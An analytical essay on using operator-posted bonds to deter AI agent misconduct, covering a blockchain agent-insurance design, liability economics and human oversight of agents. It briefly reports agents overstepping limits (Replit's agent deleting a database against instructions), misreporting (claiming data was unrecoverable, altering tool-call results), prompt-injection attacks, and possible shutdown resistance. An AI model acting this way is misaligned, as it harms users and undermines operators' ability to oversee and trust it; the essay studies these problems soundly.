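# Deterring AI agents through their operators: posted collateral when the agent owns nothing

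## Who posts the money and who does the acting

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human input. Agents send emails, edit databases, buy things and run code, and occasionally they do something their instructions forbid. One way to guard against this is for somebody to lock up a sum of money in advance, state what the agent will not do, and lose some or all of the money if a claimant proves that the agent did it. The sum, written B, is called collateral, a bond or a stake. Losing it is called forfeiture, or "slashing" in blockchain work.

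A builder who backs a job with his own money has a reason to build well, but an AI agent has no money to lose. It may control a bank account or a crypto wallet, but the contents belong to a person or a firm. A bill that Argentina's president advertised as creating "non-human corporations" would not change this. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, the bill requires a human administrator and makes the company liable for damage that its AI systems cause. So whoever runs the agent has to post the bond, and it is not obvious how the operator's loss is supposed to change the agent's behaviour.

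There are four roles to distinguish besides the agent's. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and posts the bond (laws often say "deployer"). The developer trains the underlying model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The user gives the agent its tasks. The victim is whoever is harmed when the agent misbehaves. Suppose an airline runs a booking agent on a model rented from an AI company, and the agent cancels a passenger's flight without asking. The airline is the operator, the AI company is the developer, and the passenger is both user and victim. If the agent had cancelled a different passenger's flight, the victim would be someone who never dealt with the agent.

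### The life of a bond

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) designed and built a complete system of this kind in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, and their system serves as a running example. They call the bonded party the "agent provider". This is the firm that operates the agent and builds the software around the model, so it is the operator in the sense used here. A smart contract holds the money. This is a program on a public blockchain that pays out by fixed rules and that the operator cannot secretly change.

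The operator first writes a promise that a computer can check, such as "Never send money to account 183509." A promise like "Never send money to people I don't like" wouldn't work, because somebody would have to interpret it. Formally, the promise is a predicate φ(T; θ), where T is the record of what the agent did in a session, called the trace, and θ is a list of settings. For an email assistant, θ might name the email-sending tool, the field that holds the recipient, and an approved list containing only Alice's address. The predicate returns "violated" if any email in the trace went to anyone else, and the same trace and settings always produce the same answer. Hua and colleagues implemented five kinds of promise: no destructive action without permission, no action outside a set scope, no payment to an unapproved merchant or above a cap, no data sent to unlisted recipients, and limits on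 how often or how much the agent acts.

The operator then sets a payout p for each proven violation and locks a reserve R to fund these payouts. In the paper's example, p is 0.1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and R starts at 1 ether, enough for ten successful claims. An eleventh claimant would have to wait until somebody topped up the reserve. The contract stores the payout and hashes of the rule and its settings. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original, so the operator cannot weaken the promise after users have begun to rely on it.

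Most agents reach the outside world through tool calls, which pass through a common point in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and its user. Logging code at that point gathers evidence by recording each tool's name, inputs and reported result. The operator keeps the full log because it may contain private data. After every record, the code signs a checkpoint containing the number of records so far and a hash of all of them, and sends it to the user. It also signs a notice before each tool call, so that the operator cannot run a call and leave it out of the log. Every ten records or thirty seconds by default, the code also writes a checkpoint to the blockchain for users who don't keep their own. This process adds less than 80 milliseconds to a tool call and costs under one cent a session in fees.

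Signed checkpoints can keep an operator from defeating a claim by deleting records. In a trial on a live network, Hua and colleagues had an agent write a file outside its permitted folder, then had the operator delete the record of it before committing the log to the blockchain. A claim filed without the user's signed checkpoint failed because the remaining log showed no violation, but the same claim succeeded when the checkpoint was included.

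A user who believes that the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a small bond, which discourages claims made in the hope that the operator will not answer. The contract sets aside p from the reserve. The operator then has three days to send the log to a verifier, an independent party that compares the log with the stored fingerprints and runs the predicate. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives p and recovers the bond. If it kept the promise, p goes back to the reserve and the operator collects the user's bond. If the log is missing, late or inconsistent with any checkpoint, the verifier rules against the operator and the user collects as if the agent had broken the promise. Without that last rule, an operator facing a valid claim would do best to withhold the log. To get its money back, an operator retires the promise, waits thirty days, and withdraws whatever remains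 once no claim is open.

Hua and colleagues point out that a payout does not by itself prove that the agent did anything wrong. An operator whose server crashes at the wrong moment can forfeit money even if the agent is blameless. That penalty may well be sensible, but it is for the operator's bad record-keeping.

Other designs differ in detail, but the same party pays. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, attach collateral to each admitted action, along with its scope, evidence, payout and a plan for repairing damage. They report less uncompensated harm than under systems that only authorise actions or only repair them locally, though Hua and colleagues note that the tests used synthetic data and injected failures. Olas' *Threat model*, which sets out the assumptions behind a platform for blockchain-based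 agents, requires every operator to lock a deposit for each agent instance it owns. Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose *AgentCity*, an economy of agents under shared rules that directs every sanction at the human principal behind the agent.

### How many violations the evidence catches

A bond deters an operator only if someone can prove the violation. The attribution probability (d) is the chance that someone detects a violation and traces it to the bond while the operator can still lose the money. Hua and colleagues measured part of this probability by running agents through three standard test suites and applying their predicates to the logs. The predicates flagged 451 of the 709 runs in which the agent had broken a rule, or 63.6%. They missed many of the others because the log did not contain the relevant fact in a form that a program could read. For example, a customer might have agreed to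 a cancellation in ordinary conversation, leaving no structured record of consent. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness in two of the suites so that agents recorded such facts as explicit data, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%. The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the 298 runs without a violation under the original logging and in 7.4% under the improved logging.

The pooled figures conceal a wide spread.

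| Test suite | Runs with a violation | Caught, original logging | Caught, structured logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks hidden in the agent's inputs) | 427 | 93% | not rerun |
| τ³-bench (airline and retail customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 38% | 38% |

Most of the violations and nearly all of the early successes come from AgentDojo. Its attacks try to get the agent to do things like send money or private data to an attacker, which a list of approved recipients is well suited to catch. The customer-service suite is closer to everyday commercial work, and there the original logs supported fewer than one claim in five. ClawsBench had only eight violations, too few to support any conclusion. Outside AgentDojo, the violation labels are somewhat uncertain because they come from a majority vote of three language models. Human annotators agreed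 with that vote on 27 of 30 sampled customer-service runs and 24 of 30 office runs.

In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and typed her address into the request. The system flagged the email because the address was not on the structured list. An operator can lose money this way even when its agent does exactly what the user wanted.

All of these numbers depend on honest recording. Hua and colleagues assume that the operator installs the logging code unmodified at every point where the agent uses a tool or receives a permission, and that the log accurately records what the agent called and what happened. They also assume that the agent cannot alter the harness, get around the logging or invent a user's approval. They do not assume that the operator will preserve the log or hand it over honestly afterwards, and the checkpoints exist to deal with that.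 The protection therefore starts only once a true record exists, and it does not cover an operator that installs doctored logging code from the outset or lets its agent pass work to a second agent with no logging. The assumption about the agent may not hold in practice either. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their own tool calls returned.

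In practice d will usually be lower than the measured rates, because the verifier checks nothing until a user files a claim. Some users will not notice the violation, and others will not bother to file. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026), a position piece from a company preparing to sell guarantees for agents' work, reports one participant's count of twelve resolution requests across 96,475 registered agents on one ledger. The figure is second-hand and hard to judge without knowing how many jobs went wrong, but it gives no reason to expect users to file claims reliably.

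### What a forfeited bond can do

If the claim succeeds, forfeiting the operator's money might compensate the victim, deter the operator, deter the agent, or push a badly behaved model out of use. People who discuss agent bonds tend not to distinguish these effects, but a design can do well at one while doing nothing for another.

Under ordinary arrangements, a victim may get little compensation. Hua and colleagues note that business terms at OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. They also note that when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the refund depended on the chief executive's goodwill. A bond can improve on this, but only if the money reaches the person harmed. Moonbeam objects to draft designs that "burn" (destroy) a forfeited bond, and wants it paid to the harmed party up to the amount of the proven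 damage. AgentCity's forfeited stakes fund governance rewards, insurance and transaction subsidies. Verifiable agent insurance pays the user who filed the claim at a rate fixed in advance, regardless of the loss, and pays nothing to victims outside the session. An operator can also drain the reserve into its own wallet by provoking violations in its own sessions before real users file, although everyone can see afterwards that the reserve is empty.

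Where the money goes hardly affects the operator's incentives, as long as it does not come back to the operator. Losing 0.1 ether hurts as much whether a customer receives it or nobody does. It matters more that the operator pays for conduct that was not its own. This resembles the long-standing legal doctrine of vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a courier firm's driver knocks down a cyclist on his round, the firm has to pay even if nobody in the office was careless. SHRM's *Can a company be held liable*, a guide for human-resources managers, describes the same rule for employers, who are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Agent bonds can be at least as strict. Hua and colleagues would have the operator pay even when a user deliberately tricked the agent into the violation, because they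 think an agent should keep to its policy whatever anyone types at it. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to choose better drivers or agents and to watch them.

The driver, though, has his own reasons to be careful. He can lose his wages, his job or his licence, and the cyclist may be able to sue him as well. If he had no wages, job, licence or assets to lose, he would be judgment-proof, meaning that he owned too little to pay the penalty, and its full size would not deter him. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. He will treat it as he would a liability of $30,000, since that is all he can lose.

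Shavell's model also covers somebody who owns nothing. Let a person with assets y spend x on care, and let q(x) be the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. If liability would take everything he has, and he is indifferent to risk, his expected wealth is

(1 − q(x)) · y − x.

The only benefit of care is a higher chance of keeping y. When y is zero, the first term vanishes and only the cost of care is left, so the best choice of x is zero. Shavell proves the more general result that under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault, people with sufficiently low assets take no care. An AI agent owns nothing, so its y is zero. The agent may not want money in the first place, but that would only strengthen the conclusion, which is limited to money penalties. An agent may still keep its promises because of its training or instructions, but it would do so without a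 bond. Pommey (2026) shows that the standard result, that it makes no difference which party the penalty falls on, fails when the people taking the precautions cannot pay.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, give reasons to doubt that an operator's incentive passes down to the agent. Agents make countless decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, which is the purpose of delegating to them. Their objectives come from training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. An agent that can advance its objective by harmful means will sometimes do so without telling anyone, and its operator's fear of a fine does not affect that choice. Arbel and colleagues therefore distinguish thin identity, which ties an AI's act to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting target for sanctions. A bond of the kind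 that Hua and colleagues built supplies thin identity, since every session can be traced to a reserve and the operator who funded it, but it does not single out an agent that could be made worse off. A user may file a claim up to thirty days after the session closes, and by then the instance that misbehaved may have stopped running.

When the agent owns nothing, deterring the operator is separate from deterring the agent. Suppose two operators run the same agent on the same model, and each forfeits 0.1 ether after the agent deletes a customer's files. One then requires human approval before every deletion. The other writes off the loss as a cost of business and restarts the agent with the same instructions. The violation probability (q), the chance that the agent breaks its promise on the next job, falls for the first operator and stays the same for the second. The agent has learned nothing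 in either case. It might have held back if it had known of the bond and cared about its operator's money, but the bond would not have made it care. A third operator might switch to a better-behaved model, and if enough operators did so, the bad model would go out of use without ever having responded to a penalty.

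## When a penalty on the operator reduces harm by the agent

An operator that has lost a bond has a financial reason to add an approval step only if the step costs less than the losses it should prevent. Economists first worked out much of this reasoning for human workers. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) compares two legal rules for harm that a worker does on the job: personal liability, under which only the worker owes damages, and vicarious liability, under which the employer owes them too.

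### When it makes no difference who pays

Suppose a removal firm hires a driver whose breakages average $500 a year and who has enough savings to pay for anything he might break. If the law makes the driver pay for breakages, he will want $500 more a year in wages. If the law makes the firm pay, it can give him the same raise and require him by contract to reimburse it. Under either rule, both end up in the same financial position, and the driver has the same reason to be careful because he pays for whatever he breaks. Sykes shows that the parties can undo the law's choice in this way if the worker can pay any conceivable judgment in full and if such contracts cost little to write and enforce.

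When the worker cannot pay a judgment in full, the choice of liability rule changes how much he and the firm pay in total. According to Sykes, their joint gain from personal liability is the probability of a judgment multiplied by the amount the worker cannot pay. If a driver has $30,000 and faces a 10% chance of a $100,000 judgment, he and the firm save 0.1 × $70,000, or $7,000 on average, and his victims bear that loss. If the driver has nothing, they save $10,000. Firms may therefore prefer workers who own little, and Sykes cites a 1935 remark to that effect. Firms will also do too much business, because their costs leave out some of the damage.

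The equivalence can fail even when the worker is solvent, because the employer's right to reimbursement is worth little if it costs too much to enforce. Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely seek reimbursement.

An AI agent meets neither condition, because any reimbursement it promised its operator would come from the operator's own money. Under a rule that made only the agent liable, nobody would pay anything.

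### Passing the incentive down

An employer that has to pay for accidents wants its workers to be careful, and Sykes finds that its success in getting them to take care depends heavily on how well it can observe them. If it can cheaply see whether a worker takes care, it can give him instructions and dismiss him or withhold his fee when he disobeys. The penalty can be small because the employer imposes it every time he disobeys, not just when his carelessness happens to cause an accident. It can therefore deter even a worker with few assets.

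If the employer sees only whether an accident happened, it has to make pay depend on accidents. But if an accident would already bankrupt the worker, he has nothing more to lose, and the employer can strengthen his incentive only by paying him more when no accident happens. A long working relationship helps, since a worker may care about his next raise or keeping his job. Spot checks and audits also help, though less than continuous observation.

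Most of these tools assume that the worker wants the money or the job, which an AI agent may not. But an operator can still watch and intervene, and more directly than an employer can. An operator that wants its agent to leave the customer database alone can remove the agent's access instead of offering it a reward.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which the threat of losing pay is too weak to make an employee careful. A firm must pay for an accident costing $500,000, which has a 4% chance of happening if the employee is careless and a 1% chance if he is careful. Care takes effort that he values at $2,000 and reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worth taking. But the firm cannot see how careful he is, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold his year's pay of about $32,300. Care makes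 him three percentage points more likely to keep that pay, which is worth about $970 to him. He would take care only if he stood to lose nearly $67,000, so he takes none, and the firm pays an average of $20,000 a year for accidents.

If the state also fines him $100,000 after an accident, from assets that the firm could not have reached, he stands to lose about $133,000 in pay and fine together. Care is then worth $4,000 to him, so he takes it. The firm has to pay him more for the risk of a fine, but its total cost still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 a year, or to $37,000 if the state subtracts the fine from the firm's damages. Polinsky and Shavell recommend subtracting it, since otherwise the firm pays part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in wages. They think that employees often have too little to lose. The captain of a supertanker, for example, may own a tiny fraction of what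 an oil spill would cost. If fines are too small to produce enough care, Polinsky and Shavell would consider adding prison if its social cost is low enough.

An AI agent resembles the employee before the fine, except that it doesn't even have a year's pay to lose. Polinsky and Shavell argue that raising the firm's damages above the harm generally wouldn't help either, because a firm that pays for the whole harm already does what it can to control its employees. They allow two exceptions in a footnote. Higher damages might lead the firm to pay above-market wages, which give the employee more to lose, or to spend more on monitoring. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, regards the higher wages as only a partial remedy. Wages can't deter an agent that earns nothing, so the bond has to work through monitoring and the operator's other precautions.

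### A model of the operator's precautions

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes an operator that can afford to lose its bond and cares only about its average costs. (An operator too poor to pay would behave differently.) Let the operator spend m on precautions over some period. With no precautions, the agent breaks its promise with probability q0. Each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, k, of whatever risk remains. This k is the control effectiveness, and the violation probability is

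q(m) = q0 · e^(−k·m).

The operator loses the bond B if the agent breaks its promise and someone proves it in time, which happens with probability d·q. So it chooses m to minimise

m + d · q(m) · B.

One more dollar of precautions lowers q by k·q, which lowers the expected loss by k·d·q·B. The operator goes on spending as long as that saving exceeds a dollar, and stops when k·d·q·B = 1. The risk that remains is therefore

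q* = 1 / (k · d · B),

and the operator spends m* = ln(k·d·B·q0) / k to reach it. This holds only if 1/(k·d·B) is below q0. Otherwise even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the operator spends nothing.

Suppose that q0 is 10%, the bond is $100,000, and every violation leads to forfeiture, so that d = 1. Let k be 0.5 per $1,000, so each $1,000 of precautions removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The operator spends about $3,200 on precautions, which lowers the risk to 2%. Its expected forfeiture is then $2,000, for a total cost of about $5,200. Without precautions, its expected forfeiture would have been $10,000.

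Now suppose k is 0.1 per $1,000. The first $1,000 of precautions would reduce the operator's expected loss by only about $950, so the operator spends nothing and the risk stays at 10%. Both operators have posted the same bond and start with the same risk, but only the one with the better controls uses them.

A bond can also be too small to affect precautions. The threshold is 1/(k·d·q0), which is $20,000 for the operator with the better controls (k = 0.5) and $100,000 for the other (k = 0.1). Above the threshold, doubling the bond halves the remaining risk, but each halving costs about $1,400 in precautions for the first operator and about $6,900 for the second. Real precautions are discrete (an operator either requires approval or doesn't), so an actual operator would add them in steps as the bond increased. It would still add none if every available precaution cost more than it saved.

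Weak evidence has the same effect as a small bond, because d and B enter the formula only as a product. If d were 18%, the detection rate for Hua and colleagues' original customer-service logs, even the operator with k = 0.5 would spend nothing on precautions. If d were 60%, the rate for the improved logs with extra records, that operator would spend about $2,200 and reduce the risk to 3.3% with the same bond.

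The alternative is to raise the bond. Polinsky and Shavell give the standard rule for a firm that sometimes escapes liability, which is to divide the harm by the probability that the firm has to pay. For $100,000 of harm and an 18% chance of forfeiture, the bond comes to about $556,000. The rule is this simple only if precautions don't change the probability of forfeiture, and some precautions, such as keeping fuller logs, make a violation easier to prove.

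Even payouts as small as the 0.1 ether in Hua and colleagues' example may still give an operator reason to take precautions, because one precaution may protect many jobs. An operator that builds a single approval step for 1,000 jobs weighs its cost against 1,000 possible forfeitures, so a $100 payout on each job gives it the same incentive as a $100,000 bond on one job. But this works only if the reserve can cover the claims. If the reserve holds enough for ten payouts and the agent would commit a hundred violations, preventing a few of them saves the operator nothing unless it plans to keep refilling the reserve.

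### The decision whether to deploy

An operator can also avoid forfeiture by not running the agent. Let v be what it expects to earn from the agent before paying for precautions and forfeitures. It will deploy the agent only if v exceeds m* + d·q*·B. In the example, this threshold is about $5,200 for the operator with the better controls and $10,000 for the other. If v is $7,000 for both, only the operator with the better controls deploys the agent.

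So the bond prevents more harm at the operator that has less control over the agent, because that operator keeps the agent switched off. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the economic literature, treats this effect as the only justification for vicarious liability where employers cannot monitor their workers. The firm must at least count the damage as a cost of doing business. An operator can also restrict the agent to some tasks instead of switching it off. An airline could let its agent answer questions about refunds but have staff issue them.

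Whether it is good to keep the agent out of service depends on how the bond compares with the harm. If the bond and the harm from a violation are both $100,000, an agent that earns $7,000 and does $10,000 of expected harm is not worth running. If a violation would do only $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is $2,000, and the $100,000 bond keeps a useful agent out of service. Shavell gives this as one of two reasons for setting a firm's liability equal to the harm. Equal liability makes the product's price reflect the damage, so customers don't buy too much or too little, and it also leads the firm to take appropriate care. The operator's other liabilities should therefore count toward the total. If a contract burns the bond and the victim can still sue for the full loss, the operator may pay for the same harm twice.

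Unlike ordinary liability, a bond requires the operator to lock up money in advance. If that money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a $100,000 bond costs the operator $5,000 a year whether or not the agent causes harm. This cost therefore gives the operator no extra reason to take precautions, but it may be enough to stop a small operator from deploying a fairly safe agent.

Customers can put some of the same pressure on an operator without a bond. Sykes points out that customers who know how often a firm's workers cause losses, and how much of the loss they could recover, will pay less for a risky service. The firm then bears the cost of the risk whichever liability rule applies. Strangers who never chose to deal with the firm cannot do this. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, draws a similar contrast between a driver who decides to use an autonomous vehicle and a patient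 whose hospital uses AI without the patient knowing. On this reasoning, forfeiture adds most where strangers are at risk. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled by somebody else's booking agent has no other way to put pressure on the agent's operator. Hua and colleagues' system, however, pays only the user in the session. Covering users is still worthwhile, because few of them can know an agent's violation rate.

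The operator may also move the work to where the penalty doesn't apply. The law generally does not hold a firm liable for wrongs by independent contractors, and Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that vicarious liability encourages firms to hire contractors who are judgment-proof. An operator could similarly have its bonded agent pass the risky part of a job to a second agent that no bond covers, which would reduce the operator's forfeitures without reducing the harm.

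### Risk that no spending removes

The model so far lets the operator push the risk as close to zero as it likes, if it spends enough. That is optimistic. An agent may occasionally misread an instruction in a way that no filter or reviewer catches. Let f be the probability of a violation that the operator's precautions cannot prevent. Then

q(m) = f + (q0 − f) · e^(−k·m),

and the same reasoning as before gives a remaining risk of

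q* = f + 1 / (k · d · B)

whenever the operator spends anything at all. A larger bond shrinks the second term and leaves f where it was. The following figures use f = 1%, with q0 = 10%, d = 1 and k = 0.5 per $1,000 as before.

| Bond | Spending on precautions | Remaining risk | Expected forfeiture | Total cost to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $3,000 | 3.0% | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $7,600 | 1.2% | $12,000 | $19,600 |
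| $10,000,000 | $12,200 | 1.02% | $102,000 | $114,200 |

Raising the bond from $1 million to $10 million leads the operator to spend another $4,600 on precautions, which lowers the risk by less than a fifth of a percentage point. It also adds $90,000 to the operator's expected forfeitures. No bond, however large, gets the risk below 1% while the agent is running. The operator might lower that minimum by switching to a better model, but not by spending more on these precautions.

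A very large bond can still prevent the harm by preventing deployment. An agent that earns $50,000 is worth running under the $1 million bond but not under the $10 million one. Not deploying it is the right result if a violation would do $10 million of damage, but if the damage would be $100,000, the larger bond keeps a profitable and reasonably safe agent out of use.

### Strict forfeiture and forfeiture for fault

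All of these calculations assume strict forfeiture, where the operator loses the bond whenever someone proves a violation, however careful it has been. The alternative is a negligence rule, which takes the bond only if the operator failed to meet some standard of care. This is gentler on careful operators, but it can lead operators to take more precautions than strict forfeiture does.

Without a floor, the operator with weak controls (k = 0.1) spends nothing under strict forfeiture and expects to lose $10,000. Under a fault rule, it might instead forfeit its bond after a violation only if it had spent less than $9,900 on precautions. Spending less would cost it at least $10,000 in precautions and expected forfeitures, so it spends the $9,900, and the risk falls from 10% to about 3.7%. It does so because the last dollar needed to meet the standard removes the possibility of forfeiture altogether,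 whereas an extra dollar under strict forfeiture only makes forfeiture slightly less likely.

This extra incentive is useful when the bond is smaller than the harm. If a violation would do $500,000 of damage, the $9,900 spent on precautions prevents more than $31,000 of expected harm, and a strict $100,000 bond would have prevented none. If the damage is only $100,000, the same spending prevents about $6,300 of expected harm and isn't worth it. So a fault rule works well only if the standard is set well, and whoever sets it has to know roughly what precautions cost and how effective they are. Under strict forfeiture, the operator makes that calculation.

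A fault rule also discourages deployment less than strict forfeiture does. Suppose the operator with k = 0.5 faces a $100,000 bond, the harm is $100,000, and the standard requires the $3,200 of precautions that it would have chosen anyway. The operator complies and keeps its bond, so victims bear the remaining 2% risk. If the agent earns $4,000, the operator runs it and makes $800, while victims lose $2,000 on average. Under strict forfeiture, the operator would bear that expected loss and would not run the agent. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* describes the same problem in driving, where drivers avoid liability by keeping to a reasonable speed but still make trips whose expected harm to others exceeds the benefit to themselves, and the victims are not compensated.

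For human workplaces, Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the firm and fault-based sanctions for the employee. The firm's prices then include the cost of the harm, and the employee has a stronger incentive to be careful. When an AI agent does the work, there is no employee to sanction, so the operator would have to face both kinds of liability. It could forfeit part of its bond after any proven violation, and the rest only if it had also neglected its precautions. Kraakman describes similar composite schemes for corporate wrongdoing.

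Fault is hard to prove. Polinsky and Shavell note that a negligence rule works only if courts can observe how much care someone took, and that if courts sometimes misjudge this, people may take excessive care or give up worthwhile activities. The bond that Hua and colleagues built avoids the need to prove fault, because its predicate checks only what the agent did. A program could also check for some precautions, such as a required approval before each deletion, but a program that judged whether the operator had tested a new model thoroughly enough would be much harder to write. An operator that loses its bond only for neglecting a fixed list of precautions will tend to take only those precautions.

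Strict forfeiture also penalizes operators for false alarms. At the 6.7% false-alarm rate of Hua and colleagues' original logs, an operator with $100,000 at stake on a single job would expect to lose $6,700 even if the agent never broke a promise, assuming users claimed on every false alarm. More precautions against real violations would not reduce that loss. The operator would have to improve the evidence, write a narrower promise, or keep the agent off the job.

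## How much control operators have over their agents

A real operator's control effectiveness, k, depends on its power to change what its agent does before harm occurs. An operator that first learns on Tuesday that its agent deleted a customer's files on Monday had no control over that deletion, though it may be able to prevent the next one.

Some precautions work only if there is time to use them. An operator that means to stop its agent when something goes wrong has to notice the problem, decide what to do and then actually stop it. This prevents the harm only if

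t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time between the first sign of trouble and the damage. A deletion takes a fraction of a second, so nobody can step in once it starts, and the operator has to rely on limits that it set beforehand. A break-in that takes several days gives people a chance to intervene.

### Limits set before the agent starts

An operator that rents its model from a developer can usually switch to another model, but it then has to test its prompts and tools again, so switching helps with future jobs and not the current one. It also has to choose with limited information. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that people outside the leading AI companies know little about how those companies design and test their systems. The operator can run its own trials, but they may miss a rare fault.

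Instructions take little effort to give, and they take effect on the agent's next step. Anyone who can write to the agent can give them, including the user, but the agent may misread them or fail to follow them. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor and Replit customer. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent beforehand to make no more changes without his permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically keep customers' live databases separate from their development databases. Replit, as the operator, could have done this before the accident, while Lemkin, as the user, had little to rely on except instructions.

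Separating the databases changes the agent's permissions, which determine what it can reach and which tools it can call. Whoever runs the harness can set them, and they block forbidden tool calls even when the agent has badly misread its instructions. But permissions can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs. A booking agent has to be able to cancel flights, so it can cancel the wrong one. Its operator could still decide how much of the job to leave to staff. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, so developers can choose how much to give even a very capable agent.

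### Asking people to approve actions

An operator can also make the agent wait for approval from a member of staff or the user before it acts, which can prevent even an instant deletion. This safeguard fails when the approver doesn't understand the request or has stopped reading the requests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe, because people tire of it.

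Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on how much control people keep over their agents when they can choose. The study covers interactive sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, with data from late 2025 to early 2026. A programmer who uses Claude Code for their own work is both operator and user. By default, the agent asks for approval before every action, but the programmer can turn this off. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

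Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something needs correcting.

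That explanation is plausible, but experienced users may still not prevent more harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many of these interruptions were meant to improve the result. The figures don't show how often users stopped a forbidden action, or tried to and were too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a programmer who has turned off approvals and looks away for a minute will usually come back to finished work.

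People also supervised difficult work less closely. Among the agents of Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. In Claude Code, the agent partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask, so an operator gets this benefit by choosing the model, but the agent may still fail to ask when it matters.

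A less laborious approach is to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. These made up about 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and each approval takes ten seconds, approving all of them would take nearly three hours, while approving the eight irreversible ones would take 80 seconds. If most of the serious harm comes from those eight, the operator gets most of the protection in less than a hundredth of the time, which means a much higher k. But the harness has to identify which actions are irreversible, and that can depend on the operator, since deleting a database is reversible only if somebody kept a backup.

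Across all the tool calls in the study, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The researchers used Anthropic's own model, Claude, to make these estimates, and privacy rules prevented them from checking the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the work before anyone relies on it. Anthropic also could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere in their systems, so actual supervision may be higher.

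Even in software, people do not always check the finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written code changes that established projects accepted in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them on GitHub, the site hosting the code. The sample is small, and whoever directed the agent may have read the code without leaving a formal review. But the median change by OpenAI's Codex agent went from proposal to acceptance in 11 minutes, which left little time to read it.

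### Monitoring, shutdown and retraining

Monitoring means checking the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, while it works. The operator's staff or a second model can do this. A model may raise an alert within seconds or minutes, whereas staff who read logs once a week may take days. Either can miss a violation that looks like ordinary work, or one that never enters the record. Monitoring also only identifies a problem, as Kolt notes, so somebody still has to respond to it.

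One response is to shut the agent down. Whoever controls the computers can stop a single agent in seconds, but an operator that runs thousands of copies first has to find them all. Shutdown also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or installing programs elsewhere. Kolt adds that stopping an agent may be very costly where a business depends on it. An airline whose only booking system is an agent, for example, will hesitate to switch it off over a possibly false alert on the busiest weekend of the year. Kolt also notes that some agents might be able to resist being shut down.

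Retraining changes the model's weights to make the same violation less likely. An operator that rents its model usually has to ask the developer to do this. Retraining is slow and can't help with a job already under way. It can also fail in situations the training didn't cover, or create new faults.

### Supervising agents that are fast and hard to understand

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work well on AI agents. Even if an agent valued money, bonuses and fines would be the wrong remedy for many failures, because the agent often lacks competence rather than motivation. For example, a customer-service agent that misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case gains nothing from the mistake.

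An agent is hard to monitor when it works faster than people can read and sometimes does things nobody predicted. Some decisions, such as those an agent makes in running an online shop, are hard to judge even with a full record. People use agents to save work, and checking everything an agent does would undo that saving. A second AI system could do the checking, but it may fail in the same ways as the first. Enforcement is also hard, because the threat of losing its freedom may deter an agent as little as the threat of a fine.

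Putting the penalty on the operator gets round the agent's indifference to money, but Kolt's points about monitoring still apply in full.

However, operators and developers can do things with software that no employer can do with staff, and Kolt acknowledges several of them. An AI agent can automatically record everything it does. Developers can read its intermediate reasoning, although the text may not accurately reflect how the agent reached its decision. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that they could not run on people.

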